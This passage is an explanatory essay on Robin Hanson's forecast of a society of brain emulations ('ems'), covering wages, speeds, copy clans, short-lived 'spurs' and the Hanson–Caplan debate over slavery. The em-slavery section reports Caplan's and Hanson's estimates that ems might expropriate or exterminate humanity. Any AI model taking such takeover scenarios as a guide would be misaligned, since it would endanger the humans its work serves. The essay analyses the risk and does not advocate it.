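# Robin Hanson's "What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?"

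## What is the chapter, and what does it assume?

*What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) is a twelve-page book chapter in which the economist Robin Hanson forecasts the society that would form if people could run human brains as software and copy them. This technology, whole brain emulation, involves scanning a particular brain and running a model of its cells on a computer, so that the model behaves as the original would. Hanson calls such an emulation an "em" and treats it as a person and a worker. The chapter is the last of 21 in *Intelligence Unbound*, which Blackford and Broderick (2014) edited for Wiley.

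Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. He first studied physics and the philosophy of science, then worked for nine years on machine learning and statistics at Lockheed and NASA before earning a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology. Much of his academic work concerns prediction markets, in which traders bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

Most of the other chapters deal with a different problem from Hanson's. By the count in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, 17 of the book's 21 chapters concern mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer, and four concern superhuman artificial intelligence. The philosophers mainly argue over whether uploading is possible and whether anyone would survive it. David Chalmers and Massimo Pigliucci debate whether the right organisation is enough to make a computer conscious. Nicholas Agar argues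 that uploading is a bad bet because so much about it is in doubt. In his introduction, Broderick asks whether the uploaded personality would be you, your twin or something without precedent.

Hanson doesn't address any of this. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a 2012 talk at the Singularity Summit, he said that others had covered identity, consciousness, feasibility and timing, and that he would discuss none of them. He wanted to know what the world would be like if ems existed. *If Uploads Come First* (1994) had already given a reason to think the questions are separable. A model that acts like the original brain must act as if it feels, so many people will believe that it does. An employer needn't even believe this, as long as the em does the job. This seems fair for forecasting, but it leaves open whether the lives in the forecast are good or bad for anyone, a problem that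 Anders Sandberg takes up in the chapter just before Hanson's.

The chapter has nine headings: "Why think about ems now?", "Life among the ems", "The culture of ems", "Em identity", "Inequality", "War", "Clans", "Intelligence unbound" and "Conclusion". They resemble those of a short ethnography. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews put the chapter among the book's "futuristic phenomenologies". That label suits the title better than the contents, since Hanson promises "realistic social implications" in his abstract.

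### How an emulation would work

In the 2012 talk, Hanson named three requirements for emulation: a great deal of fast, parallel computing; a way to scan brain tissue in fine spatial and chemical detail; and a model of each type of brain cell, good enough to predict how the cell turns incoming signals into outgoing signals and changes of internal state. An engineer would then scan one person's brain, fit the right model to each cell in the scan, and connect the models the way the scanned cells are connected. The result should have the same input-output behaviour as the original brain, so you could hold a conversation with it.

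This procedure requires only knowledge at the level of cells, not a theory of intelligence. In an interview with the science writer Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compared it with moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can study the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same thing. Or the programmer can write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the old program without understanding it. Conventional AI research resembles the first approach, and brain emulation resembles the second.

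In 1994 Hanson argued from physics that cell-level models should add up to a working mind. Brain units such as synapses and cells interact locally and have limited internal states, and brains keep working through small disturbances. So a "good enough" model of each unit ought to exist, though finding it may be hard, and a brain built from such models ought to reproduce the original's general behaviour even if it misses some details. He thought Roger Penrose's suggestion that non-local quantum gravity matters in the brain was extremely unlikely to be right. The standard is still demanding, because Hanson expected most emulations that fell slightly short of it, by getting something like the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, to go mad or attempt suicide.

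### The assumptions

Hanson set out nearly the same assumptions for the scenario in the 2012 talk, two years before the chapter, and in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), two years after it.

The oldest assumption is that ems arrive before anyone can build human-level AI by other means, which gave the 1994 paper "If Uploads Come First" its title. In the book, Hanson supposes that when ems arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human-level abilities, which leaves a long period of heavy demand for em labour. If cheaper software could do the same work, few firms would hire ems. As of late 2026, this is the most doubtful of the assumptions.

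The argument depends most on copying. An operator with blank hardware can turn one em into two with identical memories, skills and habits, which then diverge as their experiences differ. An operator can also store an em as a file, restore it later, or send it over a communication line to a machine on another continent. In the book, Hanson estimates that ems can afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time. A firm can therefore train one worker and employ a million copies. Hanson derives most of his economics from this, including the conclusion that wages fall nearly to the cost of the hardware.

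Ems can also run at different speeds, and Hanson assumes that the cost of running one is roughly proportional to its speed. In the talk he thought this would hold up to perhaps ten million times human speed, and in the book he claims it holds from at least a million times slower than human speed to at least a million times faster. A kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, lives through a year in under nine hours. Proportional cost means that an hour of an em's thinking costs about the same at any speed, so employers can choose the speed that suits the task. If cost rose much faster than speed, the fast bosses who appear throughout the scenario would be a luxury.

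In this scenario, nobody can redesign the mind. Hanson described each em as "a big opaque black box" that you either use or don't. You can't extract the part that does music and run it alone, or merge two copies that have diverged. The book allows a limited set of tweaks, because complex brains remain poorly understood. This fits the way ems are made, since engineers who have copied a brain without understanding it can't improve it much. Hanson doesn't expect this limit to last forever. In 1994 he wrote that the upload era would end once people could merge copies or split off parts of minds, and that projecting beyond that point was especially hard.

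I think it is easy to miss how much depends on this restriction.

Hanson can apply economics to ems because he assumes that their minds stay close to human ones. An em remembers being human and, as Hanson said in the talk, still falls in love, argues and gossips, so findings about human workers, friends and rivals should carry over. Minds that engineers could rearrange at will might have no use for friendship or status, and social science would offer little insight into them.

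Hanson also sets his analysis after the transition, when ems have settled into their new world, and assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He argued that supply and demand is the case economists predict best, and that it gives a reference point for judging any intervention. He doesn't claim that regulation would be absent or unwelcome.

### Social theory, common sense and trends

In the abstract of *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* Hanson calls his approach "somewhat unusual" because it uses basic social theory, as well as common sense and trend projection, to work out what a future society would be like. In *The economics of brain emulations* (2009) he complained that technologists foresee particular devices in some detail but then rely on amateur intuitions about their social effects. In his essay *The Economics of Science Fiction* he observed that economists looking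 more than a few years ahead nearly always drop specific technologies and talk about aggregate growth. He wanted to fill this gap by applying standard economics to a strange premise, with as little originality as possible.

In the 2012 talk, Hanson sorted his conclusions by how much each one assumes. His predictions of bigger organisations, more specialised jobs and more inequality assume only a large, rich future. His predictions of rapid growth and falling wages assume machines that can replace workers wholesale and that factories can copy, whether or not the machines began as brains. Only his conclusions about personality, friendship and teams assume emulation in particular. A reader who doubts that ems will ever exist can therefore reject a good part of the forecast, but still has to consider the conclusions that don't depend on ems.

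Each conclusion Hanson adds this way is another chance to be wrong, and he accepts this. In the interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Fitch noted that the book puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand.

### Foragers, farmers and industry

Hanson bases his trend projection on three eras of the human past. Foragers hunted and gathered in small wandering bands. Farmers settled, which brought villages, property and organised war. Industry brought large cities, firms and mass schooling. He estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years or so under industry.

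Farming thus sped growth up about 250-fold, and industry about 67-fold. If the next transition sped growth up by a similar factor, the economy would go from doubling every 15 years to doubling every three to twelve weeks. Two transitions are weak evidence for a rule, and Hanson supports the estimate in the book with a separate one based on how long today's factories would need to reproduce their own mass. He arrives at a doubling time of a few weeks.

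Hanson argued that the economy could grow this fast once factories can make workers as well as machines. Factories today can make machines quickly, but nobody can make people quickly, and a worker with 1,000 machines produces little more than a worker with 500. A questioner at the talk asked whether such growth would tear society apart. Hanson replied that the speed at which people can cope with change limits growth, so if ems could not adapt, he would have to predict a slower rate.

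On these figures, Hanson estimates that the em era would last only a year or two by the calendar, which a kilo-em would experience as one or two thousand years.

Hanson also uses the eras to gauge how different the next one might be. He ends the chapter's abstract by suggesting that lives in the next era might differ from ours as much as ours differ from farmers' lives, or farmers' from foragers'. In the book he adds that strong cultural pressure turned foragers into farmers, that growing wealth has since let people drift back towards forager habits, and that poor, hard-working ems would move towards farmer ways again. This part of the comparison does not depend on the growth arithmetic.

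### Why think about ems now?

Hanson has given several answers over the years to the question in his first heading. One is that the subject is easier to study than it looks. In the 1994 paper he compared most of the future to fog and an upload transition to the crack of dawn, an event so sharp that its effects stand out even if everything before it is obscure. In *The Age of Em* he says that past forecasters foresaw, at least dimly, the social effects of disruptive technologies.

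His other answer is practical. In 1994 Hanson advised readers to diversify or save more, because if wages are going to collapse while the total value of land, shares and other capital soars, people who live by their wages need to own some capital beforehand. He also warned against delaying the technology, because delay would make the transition more sudden and more unequal. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first uploads would be cheaper to copy and run fast, and a few early ones could fill most jobs before others entered the market. This argument assumes that hardware keeps improving while emulation does not, which is plausible if governments ban emulation but don't restrict computing.

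### From the 1994 paper to the book

By 2014 Hanson had been working on this scenario for twenty years. *If Uploads Come First*, published in the magazine *Extropy*, already described copying, falling wages, variable speeds and "team families", groups of colleagues who are copied together. It discussed the evolution of values more than the later work did, arguing that uploads willing to copy themselves and work for little would soon outnumber the rest. The short paper on the economics of brain emulations followed in December 2008, in a collection on human enhancement, and argued for applying professional social science to the subject. Early in 2014 Hanson published a magazine article, "When the Economy Transcends Humanity", which he said in the blog post *Me in The Futurist* broke no new ground but might be more accessible. The chapter followed in August.

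In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expanded the sketch into something close to a reference work. He added calculations about cooling pipes, energy use, signal delays and building heights, and also covered business institutions, law, politics, software and mating. He developed the idea of the "spur", a copy that an em makes for a short task and then ends or retires, as the ordinary unit of em labour. A revised 2018 paperback had four new sections and 18% more text.

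The book has also drawn much more attention than the chapter. Hanson's CV lists 151 citations for the book, 78 for the 1994 paper and 3 for the chapter, as of April 2022.

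## How would ems work and live from day to day?

Most of what Hanson predicts about an em's day follows from how little the em earns.

### Why wages fall

The argument is ordinary supply and demand. In an illustrative case, a human engineer earns $50 an hour, and the hardware, energy and cooling for one em at human speed cost $1 an hour. A firm that runs an engineer em at the going wage makes $49 an hour, so it makes more copies, and its rivals do the same. If the extra engineers push the wage down to $30, each copy still brings in $29 more than it costs, so firms keep copying until the wage is close to $1. An em who insists on $10 loses the job to copies of another em who will accept $2.

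Training adds little to an em's wage. If it costs $1 million to train one engineer and the firm makes a million copies, each copy has to earn back $1 over a whole career. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave the general rule that the wage for a type of job falls to the cost of the hardware, plus the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Two are enough because equally good ems will underbid each other, whereas a lone expert can name a price.

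In *The Age of Em*, Hanson puts a figure on "near subsistence". Once firms have scanned about 1,000 humans who compete for jobs, and have about 1,000 useful tweaks to apply to them, almost all wages should be within roughly a factor of four of the running cost, or up to $4 in the example. Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until workers earn just enough to live. According to an Econlib post on the book, this model has failed to describe humans for centuries, but would work once people could copy minds like software.

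I find this the most secure step in the forecast, given the assumptions. It depends on factories being able to make em computers quickly. If they couldn't, computer rents would rise, and the computers' owners would collect what the engineers had lost. Minimum wage laws could also interfere. Hanson told io9 that they might hold pay up, but would handicap any jurisdiction that adopted them and tempt employers to run hidden copies, so enforcement might have to be draconian.

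When a questioner at the 2012 talk asked how the economy could grow rapidly while wages fell, Hanson replied that the number of workers grows much faster than the wage falls.

### Living at a thousand times human speed

In the same example, a kilo-em costs $1,000 per calendar hour and does 1,000 hours of thinking in that time. It experiences one calendar day as 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, so an economy that doubles every month doubles about once every 82 years from the kilo-em's perspective. Growth this fast would seem slower to a typical em worker than our growth does to us.

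Hanson expects kilo-ems to be typical because slower ems would see their jobs change beyond recognition before their careers ended, and much faster ems would have trouble meeting one another. Human reactions take about a tenth of a second, so a kilo-em's take about a ten-thousandth, long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back. Two kilo-ems within that distance can share a virtual room without noticing a delay. Hanson gives 15 kilometres in the book, though in Future Thinkers' *Robin Hanson* he said it was more like 40; both distances are about the size of a city.

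Some jobs call for other speeds. An em running a tiny, fast-moving factory has to think fast, while one steering a supertanker can think slowly. Bosses gain the most from speed. In the talk, Hanson described a 341-person firm in which each boss manages four people. The top 21 bosses spend most of their time meeting with one another. A single em running 21 times faster could replace them all, and subordinates could speed up briefly to meet with this boss. He expected such firms to grow larger than ours, and speed to become a mark of class, since fast ems would tend to be older, richer and in charge.

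### Work, leisure and retirement

Ems in Hanson's book work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day. In the talk, he guessed that about 80% of the work would be office work in virtual reality. The rest would need physical bodies, sized to suit the task and the mind's speed. A kilo-em's natural body would be about a millimetre tall.

Ems' virtual surroundings can be splendid because they cost little compared with running an em's brain. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes Hanson as saying that ems in virtual reality need never experience hunger, disease or intense pain, or see anything ugly. But an artificial character who could hold a real conversation would cost about as much to run as another em, so ems couldn't afford to fill their virtual worlds with them. Hanson told io9 that working ems would be wary of relaxing in unfamiliar virtual worlds, in case one proved too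 enjoyable to leave.

Ems would usually run faster during leisure than during work, so an em could take a whole day off while its colleagues waited only two minutes. This would cost no more than slower leisure, because an hour of experience has the same price at any speed.

Hanson expects em minds to age, even though software doesn't wear out. As a brain accumulates adaptations to its circumstances, it gets worse at adapting to new ones. After a few subjective centuries, an em could no longer compete with younger ems and would have to retire. Most workers would be near their peak, at a subjective age of 50 or more. Even the short-lived copies who do most of the work would remember a long career.

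Retirement is cheap if the retiree slows down. A kilo-em who drops to human speed cuts its bill from $1,000 an hour to $1 in the example, which a modest investment could cover. To the retiree, the world seems to speed up. In the talk, Hanson called this "not such a bad retirement perhaps", with all the future's novelties still to see. But a slow retiree experiences little time before something goes wrong. If the em era lasts a year or two by the calendar, a retiree at human speed experiences only a year or two before whatever comes next. Hanson accepts the general point, and says that revolutions, wars and other upheavals would limit how long retirees could expect to live.

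### Farmer-like values

Hanson expects ems to put more value than we do on honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work, and less on leisure, travel, variety, sharing and consensus. He argues that the social pressure that once turned foragers into farmers works best on people too poor to ignore it, and ems, like farmers, would be poor. Attitudes to sex could be an exception and stay relaxed, because ems reproduce by copying and nobody needs to police sexual behaviour for the sake of the next generation. Religions could survive, although believers would have to work out what death means for a copy and who answers for a copy's sins.

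Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's friend and colleague at George Mason University, disputed the link between wealth and values in a review on Econlib (2016). He said income has almost no correlation with conservatism, since richer people are more liberal on social questions and more conservative on economic ones. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that he had cited studies of culture and wealth across nations and had explained what he meant by "conservative."

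This is partly a disagreement about words, and I think there is a better objection. Ems would have low wages but no hunger, sickness or grime, so if scarcity made farmers strict because a bad harvest could kill them, it isn't obvious that ems in beautiful virtual rooms would turn strict too. Selection seems a stronger reason than poverty, because firms will make more copies of people who like to work than of people who like to travel, however poverty affects anyone's values.

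### Hot cities

Travel to and from the centre limits the size of human cities. Ems can meet without moving their brains, so Hanson expects most of them to live in a few enormous cities. Caplan wondered why virtual beings would need cities at all. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson replied that virtual meetings are a nearly perfect substitute for real ones only at close range, because fast ems notice signal delays even across a city. He added that perhaps a fifth of ems do physical work, and that all ems run on hardware that needs physical support.

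The hardware is packed closely together and gives off heat. In the book, cooling pipes take up about half the volume of a city. They may bring in a slurry of ice and carry out water close to boiling, in which case the hardware beside the outgoing pipes is also that hot. Land near the centre is expensive, so buildings extend high into the air and deep underground. Nobody has a reason to keep the city fit for human bodies, and besides the heat it may have pressures, vibrations and chemical concentrations that people couldn't tolerate. In its abstract, *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* describes em cities as "likely toxic to ordinary humans" and leaves humans in control of most of the rest of the Earth.

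### What happens to ordinary humans

Humans can't live on an em's wage. If a competent em engineer costs $1 an hour, no firm will pay a human engineer much more, and that won't cover food and rent. But according to the abstract, humans "mostly live comfortably on their em-economy investments". At the start, humans own everything from which the em economy grows, and their holdings grow with it. In another invented example, $10,000 in shares that doubled every month for a year would become about $41 million. The human share of all wealth would fall, but human holdings would be so large that this would hardly matter.

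The comfortable life forecast in the abstract is for people who own assets, such as the $10,000. "Mostly" describes humans as a group, and many people own no land, shares or patents. Hanson told io9 that people without assets "may or may not get charity from other humans", and that charity from ems might consist mainly of a chance to become one. He also thought rich people might keep human servants as status symbols. A tiny tax on such fast-growing wealth could support everyone, but Hanson's scenario assumes little regulation, so we can't assume there would be one.

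Owners need others to respect their property. Hanson compares humans to today's retirees, who produce little and own a lot, and whom nobody robs as a class because that would threaten the laws and markets everyone else uses. But workers today also expect to retire themselves, whereas ems don't expect to become human. Hanson answers in the book that ems will have slow retirees of their own, who are vulnerable in the same way. This protects humans only if ems can't easily treat the two groups differently, and governments have often confiscated one group's property while the courts kept working for everyone else.

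Caplan made a sharper objection on Econlib. Millennia of em experience fit into one human year, so even if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he calculated that the chance per human year is around 40%. That figure requires about 100 generations in the year. Kilo-ems with generations of 25 subjective years would have 40, which lowers the chance to about 18%, still a frightening risk for humans living on dividends. Both figures assume that the risk is the same in every generation, though institutions that survive the first few may be sturdier.

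Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee. Caplan responded by asking whether the calculation was wrong and, if so, why, but didn't get a direct answer. After a public debate in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib that Hanson put the chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year at 30%. Hanson commented on the post that he had meant at most 30%, and wasn't sure what he had actually said. A risk anywhere near that size is hard to reconcile with the abstract, in which humans mostly live in comfort.

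### Would ems be slaves?

Supply and demand determine the price of an em's work but not who owns the em. Hanson made this point to io9, then argued that slavery earns owners little when wages are near subsistence, because an owner's profit is what the slave produces minus what the slave costs to keep. If an em produces $1.10 an hour and costs $1 to run, the owner gets ten cents and still has to pay for guarding and supervision. This argument works well only once competition has pushed wages close to the running cost. By Hanson's own estimate, wages could be as high as four times that cost, and the owner would then make $3 an hour on an em that costs $1 to run.

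It also assumes that a slave works no harder than a free em, which Caplan denies. In his fullest statement of the argument, from July 2016, he says that most people won't sympathize with ems as fellow humans, so the law won't treat them as human either. Humans will decide, out of self-interest, whom to copy and what the copies wake up to. Slave owners have often used rewards as well as threats, but Caplan thinks this was mainly because they couldn't tell what each slave was capable of. An owner who threatened to kill everyone who missed a quota, and set the quota too high, would kill most of his workforce. With ems, an owner could first test a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieve, and then demand the same of all the others on pain of torture. Caplan also expects owners to choose docile people to copy, so rebellion would be rare and humans would stay in control.

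Caplan concluded that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves "with little human personality". He doubts that ems would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome, with humans rich and safe. His 40% warning was about the world as Hanson describes it; he expects docile ems to threaten nobody.

Hanson first replied that pain is a poor motivator for the jobs ems would do. He wrote in *Caplan on Age of Em* that, according to research on motivating workers, threats of pain are useful only for the most routine physical labour. He argued that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, and nobody gets good work from them by torture. Caplan answered that this research covers workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who weren't, built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. I think Caplan is right about the gap in the evidence,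 and Hanson never really filled it. But one weapons programme is weak evidence for a claim about a whole economy, and those scientists were hardly docile nonentities.

Hanson then reviewed slavery in *The Future of Slavery*. He distinguished full control, in which an owner directs a slave's actions by threats, from looser arrangements in which slaves keep some discretion and some of their earnings, or owe a debt. Owners tended to choose looser arrangements for complex jobs, where initiative and care matter. Most em jobs are complex, so he thought that "debt should be good enough". The economic historian Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, corrected parts of this review. Hanson had put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, but they made up at least a quarter in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. He had also suggested that weak credit markets might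 explain why owners there didn't turn slaves into debtors, but historians have found well-developed credit markets. His other explanation remains, that full control was especially productive on plantations. This supports his distinction between simple and complex work, but it also means that forced labour can outperform the alternatives on a very large scale.

Hanson has the stronger argument about docility. Caplan argued in Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test* that docile slaves are more profitable because owners needn't spend resources on frightening them. Hanson answered, in an addition to *My Caplan Turing Test*, that obedience could matter that much only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. He added that very docile workers would be badly suited to jobs that need creativity and initiative. Either way, he thought, free workers would have a big advantage over slaves. Caplan's point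 is a reason to prefer docile workers, other things being equal, but it doesn't show that firms would choose the meekest engineer over the best one. Hanson asked for studies showing that robot-like workers are the most productive, and Caplan cited none.

Much of Hanson's book *The Age of Em* depends on which people firms would copy and how they would treat the copies. Caplan wrote on Econlib in June 2016 that at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong if firms copied the most robot-like people and enslaved them. He lowered the figure to 80% after checking a sample of pages. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted the same sample again and got 63%, or 31% after excluding disagreements that came from treating ems as robots.

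Hanson's other defence concerns the first ems. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he pointed out that early scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. He pictures high earners at the peak of their careers, who volunteer in a world that forbids slavery. But in his account, destructive scans of the most promising young children soon follow, and it is hard to see how a child could volunteer for that. Consent to a scan also doesn't bind whoever holds the file later. Hanson admits that he can't offer much assurance about future attitudes, and that if slavery were legal, copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole sector.

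Caplan's argument also has a gap, which a reader named Peter McCluskey pointed out in the comments on Caplan's July post. A human owner who checks on the workers once a day would visit ordinary ems about once every three or four of their years. For the fastest managers, millennia may pass between visits. The owner would have to leave supervision to other ems, who remember being human and may well sympathise with the workers. Caplan didn't explain how humans would keep control under that arrangement.

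Hanson came closest to conceding the principle in *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, after reading what Southern slave owners wrote about managing slaves. He gathered that most beatings enforced petty rules about dress, visits and bedtimes, and had little to do with getting more work done. He took this to suggest that masters over-manage at the expense of efficiency, in which case tougher competition should produce fewer such masters. But if close control of people's lives really is efficient, he wrote, a more competitive world would have more of it, leading to widespread slavery in effect if not in name.

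## How would copies see themselves and one another?

In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?*, Hanson expects ems to care less about being talented individuals and more about belonging to a particular team, because all members of a copy clan (the ems copied from one original human) have the same abilities. So clans "coordinate to show off common clan abilities", in the words of the abstract, while each em shows its identity, ability and loyalty as a member of its team.

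Marta is an invented em, one of two billion copies of a gifted logistics manager. A firm that lays cooling pipes must choose between a Marta and a John to schedule a crew of forty. Thousands of firms already employ both, so this firm can look up how fast each kind of em works, how often it quarrels and how long it takes to train. One Marta can't change that record much in an interview, but the clan as a whole can. In the book, Hanson expects clans to pay for young members to do impressive things that many older copies can later brag about. The Martas might put one young Marta through years of mathematics until she wins a prize, and then copy her.

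Suppose the firm decides to hire a Marta and three of them apply. They are equally clever, so the firm must choose on other grounds. One spent six years on a similar crew, and another walked out on her last team halfway through a contract. The first will talk about her old crew and bring its foreman to vouch for her, because the firm can't learn her work history from the clan's record.

This is ordinary signalling economics, in which people put effort into showing what others can't already see. Ems would know a lot about each other in advance. In the 2012 talk, Hanson said that a society copied from a few hundred people might go back to something like a forager band, where everyone knew everyone. You may never have met the George in your meeting, who is "one of seven trillion Georges, but you know George."

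The argument works better for hiring than for daily life. Hanson expects ems to avoid putting two copies of one person on a team, so Marta is probably the only Marta on her crew. Her gift for scheduling would then set her apart every day, and she could easily be proud of it.

### Why firms would copy whole teams

Copying complicates friendship. If a firm makes three copies of you and five of your best friend, it is unclear who is friends with whom. Hanson raised this problem in 1994, when he asked which copies should get the Christmas cards. In the talk, he proposed copying people in groups of perhaps a hundred or a thousand, with most friends and lovers inside the group. Every copy of the group then contains one copy of each friend, and the members can end or retire together.

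The book limits this to jobs that many employers need done. Ems in these mass markets start and stop together, almost never separate, and mostly socialise with each other. In niche markets, where an employer may want only one or two of a given specialist, colleagues join and leave more as they do now.

Team copying also gives Marta a much stronger reason to be loyal to her crew than a good interview does. A firm that needs a thousand pipe crews will copy the crew with the best results, so whether this Marta is copied a thousand times depends on how well the other 39 members perform and whether the crew gets along.

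It is less clear how copied teams would treat each other. While working on the book, Hanson wrote a blog post, *Help Me Imagine*, that asked readers to picture a close community of fifty to a few hundred people, copied a hundred times five years ago. Its members might ignore the other copies, or they might follow them closely, compare how many copies of their own marriage have survived, and even eat the same dinners to keep the comparison useful. He saw that close comparison would change the marriages themselves. For example, your spouse may not mind that you stayed late at a party, but then decide to be furious after learning that most other copies of him were.

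In the book, Hanson expects ems to keep their working relationships similar, so they can learn from each other, but their friendships different, to emphasise loyalty and natural feeling. He expects newly copied teams to develop their own cultures quickly. He leaves open whether the sense of being the same person fades gradually as copies diverge or ends suddenly at some point. No human has been in this situation, so there is little evidence beyond readers' guesses about how they would feel.

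### Dying, or forgetting an afternoon

Spurs, the copies made for short tasks, do most of the work in Hanson's scenario, and many would last only an hour or so.

The talk gives the example of a plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each does a two-hour job, then all but one of them end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. If he is awake for 16 hours, he remembers two hours of work and 14 of leisure. Any plumber who survives the job will therefore truthfully describe an easy life, but the thousand copies together worked 2,000 hours, so plumbing takes up more than 99% of their combined waking time.

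Spurs save money because people don't work equally well all day. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, pointed out that human output varies a lot with fatigue, boredom and distraction, and that nobody works while asleep. An employer could store an em's state at its best moment, run a copy for an hour, delete it, and start the next task with a fresh copy. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on short tasks. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but notes that the em who carries on learns nothing from what its spurs did.

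Suppose Marta splits at noon so that one copy can do four hours of paperwork and then end. When the work is done, the copy might think that a person with her own thoughts and memories is about to die, or that Marta is fine and just won't remember the paperwork. Hanson expects ems to take the second view. Shulman credits him with comparing this, in 1994, to waking up after a night of carousing with no memory of it.

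Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who has written a paper with Hanson, thought the ems in the book were more rational than humans usually are. He added that if ems really are emulated humans, they may not want a short life followed by a long retirement. Hanson replied that he was relying on culture more than on rationality, since a culture can pressure people into finding ways to accept what it requires of them.

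Cultures have persuaded people to accept worse, including death in battle. Selection would help too. If spurs halve costs, a clan that refuses to use them can't compete at near-subsistence wages, and most of the remaining ems will be ones who don't mind. Only a few hundred suitable people need to exist for this to happen. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a teleporter that destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive, and slightly fewer thought that you die.

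But unlike the teleported person, who loses nothing, the spur loses an afternoon. Timing is also a problem. At noon, Marta agrees that one of two future Martas will end at four. At four, one Marta knows that she is the one. Remembering that she agreed may help her, but many people regret agreements they made only hours earlier.

Retirement is a weaker consolation for a spur than for an em that has had a career. Suppose one job uses the hardware of a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, to run a new spur every subjective hour. That makes 1,000 spurs per calendar hour. If they all retire to human speed, each costs a thousandth as much to run as a working kilo-em, so the retirees cost as much as the worker after one calendar hour and 24 times as much after a day. At a millionth of human speed, a whole year's retirees would add less than 1% to the bill, apart from storage, but each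 would experience only about half a minute per calendar year, so Fortnow's phrase about a long retirement overstates what they would get.

Spurs have uses besides cheap labour, and some of those uses depend on the copy ending. A spur can audit a firm's private accounts, report only whether it found a crime, and then end, so nothing else it saw gets out. Hanson also describes a "safe" that lets out only a yes or a no. If Marta wants to convince John of something she can't reveal, each of them puts a spur inside. Marta's spur tells John's everything, and John's spur answers whether John would agree.

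### What a clan does for its members

In Hanson's account, ems trust their clans more than people trust their families or even identical twins, so clans can do several jobs that families, insurers and unions do now.

A clan could also advise its members. Suppose Marta is thinking of marrying a John on her crew. The clan may have records of 40,000 marriages between Martas and Johns, including how they ended and what the couples fought about. These records would be a better guide than statistics are for human couples, because the people in them are nearly the same as Marta and her John. Hanson imagines clans offering such coaching through a voice in the member's head. He thinks it would be less useful in a team with an unusual culture, because the members' lives would be less comparable with those of their copies.

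Clans could also be legally liable for their members' actions. A spur might steal something and end an hour later, leaving nobody to punish. In the talk, Hanson suggested holding the other copies responsible, which would push clans to police themselves to protect their reputations. A clan that pays for damage done by any member in effect insures everyone who deals with its members, and with that protection, a firm can hire a Marta it has never met.

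Clans would also bargain over pay and buy goods as a group. In 1994 Hanson compared trained uploads to software, which sells for more than it costs to copy because the developer has to recover the cost of writing it. A clan that invested heavily in training might likewise limit its numbers to keep its wages up. Shulman noted that a clan with shared values could do this without legal enforcement, because its members would choose not to make extra copies.

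A thief who steals one file can ruin this arrangement by making copies that compete with the clan for work. The thief can also interrogate or torture the copies. Hanson expected ems to be obsessed with "mind theft", but thought some would give up trying to prevent it and become open source, letting anyone who pays for the hardware run them. Other ems could then charge only for what they do better than the free ones.

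This trust between copies creates problems for others. A firm that asks one John to judge another John's work may not get an honest answer. Hanson considers clan nepotism a worse problem than family nepotism is today, and thinks ems would rely less on professional experts because of it. Politics would also be difficult, because with one vote per em, a clan could win an election by making copies the night before. Hanson prefers votes weighted by speed, although counting them would require intrusive monitoring. He expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate firms and cities.

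### Why a few hundred clans would dominate

Today even the best contract lawyer has only so many hours, so most clients hire someone else. But an em lawyer can be copied, and a firm that can have as many copies of the best one as it wants has little reason to hire the second best. In the talk, Hanson guessed that most ems might come from about 300 humans, or roughly one in every 23 million people then alive. He told both Horgan and the Jim Rutt Show that it would be a few hundred, while in the book the 1,000 most productive clans earn most wages. He compares their members to Olympic gold medallists, billionaires and heads of state.

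A large clan also gives its members better statistics and employers a better-known record. Ems from the big clans know each other by a single name and, Hanson thinks, discriminate against ems from rare ones. A newcomer has to be better than established ems by enough to overcome this. In the talk, he added that the first people scanned could fill many niches and gain experience before others arrived.

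One clan wouldn't take every job, though, because jobs differ and Hanson expects good teams to mix ways of thinking. He had warned in 1994 that a large family of copies might do badly in trades that depend on creativity, because its members think too much alike.

The argument that ems would be concentrated in relatively few clans is stronger than the argument for the specific number. Whether 300 or 30,000 clans survive depends on how much better the best people are than the next best, and on how much variety employers want. Low wages make the smaller number more likely, because an em that produces 5% less may not be able to pay for its hardware. Hanson treats a much larger number of viable clans as a variation on his main scenario.

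### Equal wages and very unequal wealth

Copying should make wages more equal, because skill would no longer be scarce. In a passage from the book that Econlib quotes, Hanson notes that firms now hire fewer lawyers relative to janitors because lawyers are expensive. If both cost about the same, firms will hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

Wealth is different because it accumulates. When rich people die, their children are usually worse at getting rich, and the fortune shrinks or gets divided. An em that never dies can keep investing.

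An illustration shows how much this could matter. Suppose everyone starts with the same amount and earns returns that vary independently from year to year, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the logarithm of wealth. The spread grows with the square root of time:

spread after *t* years = 0.2 × √*t*

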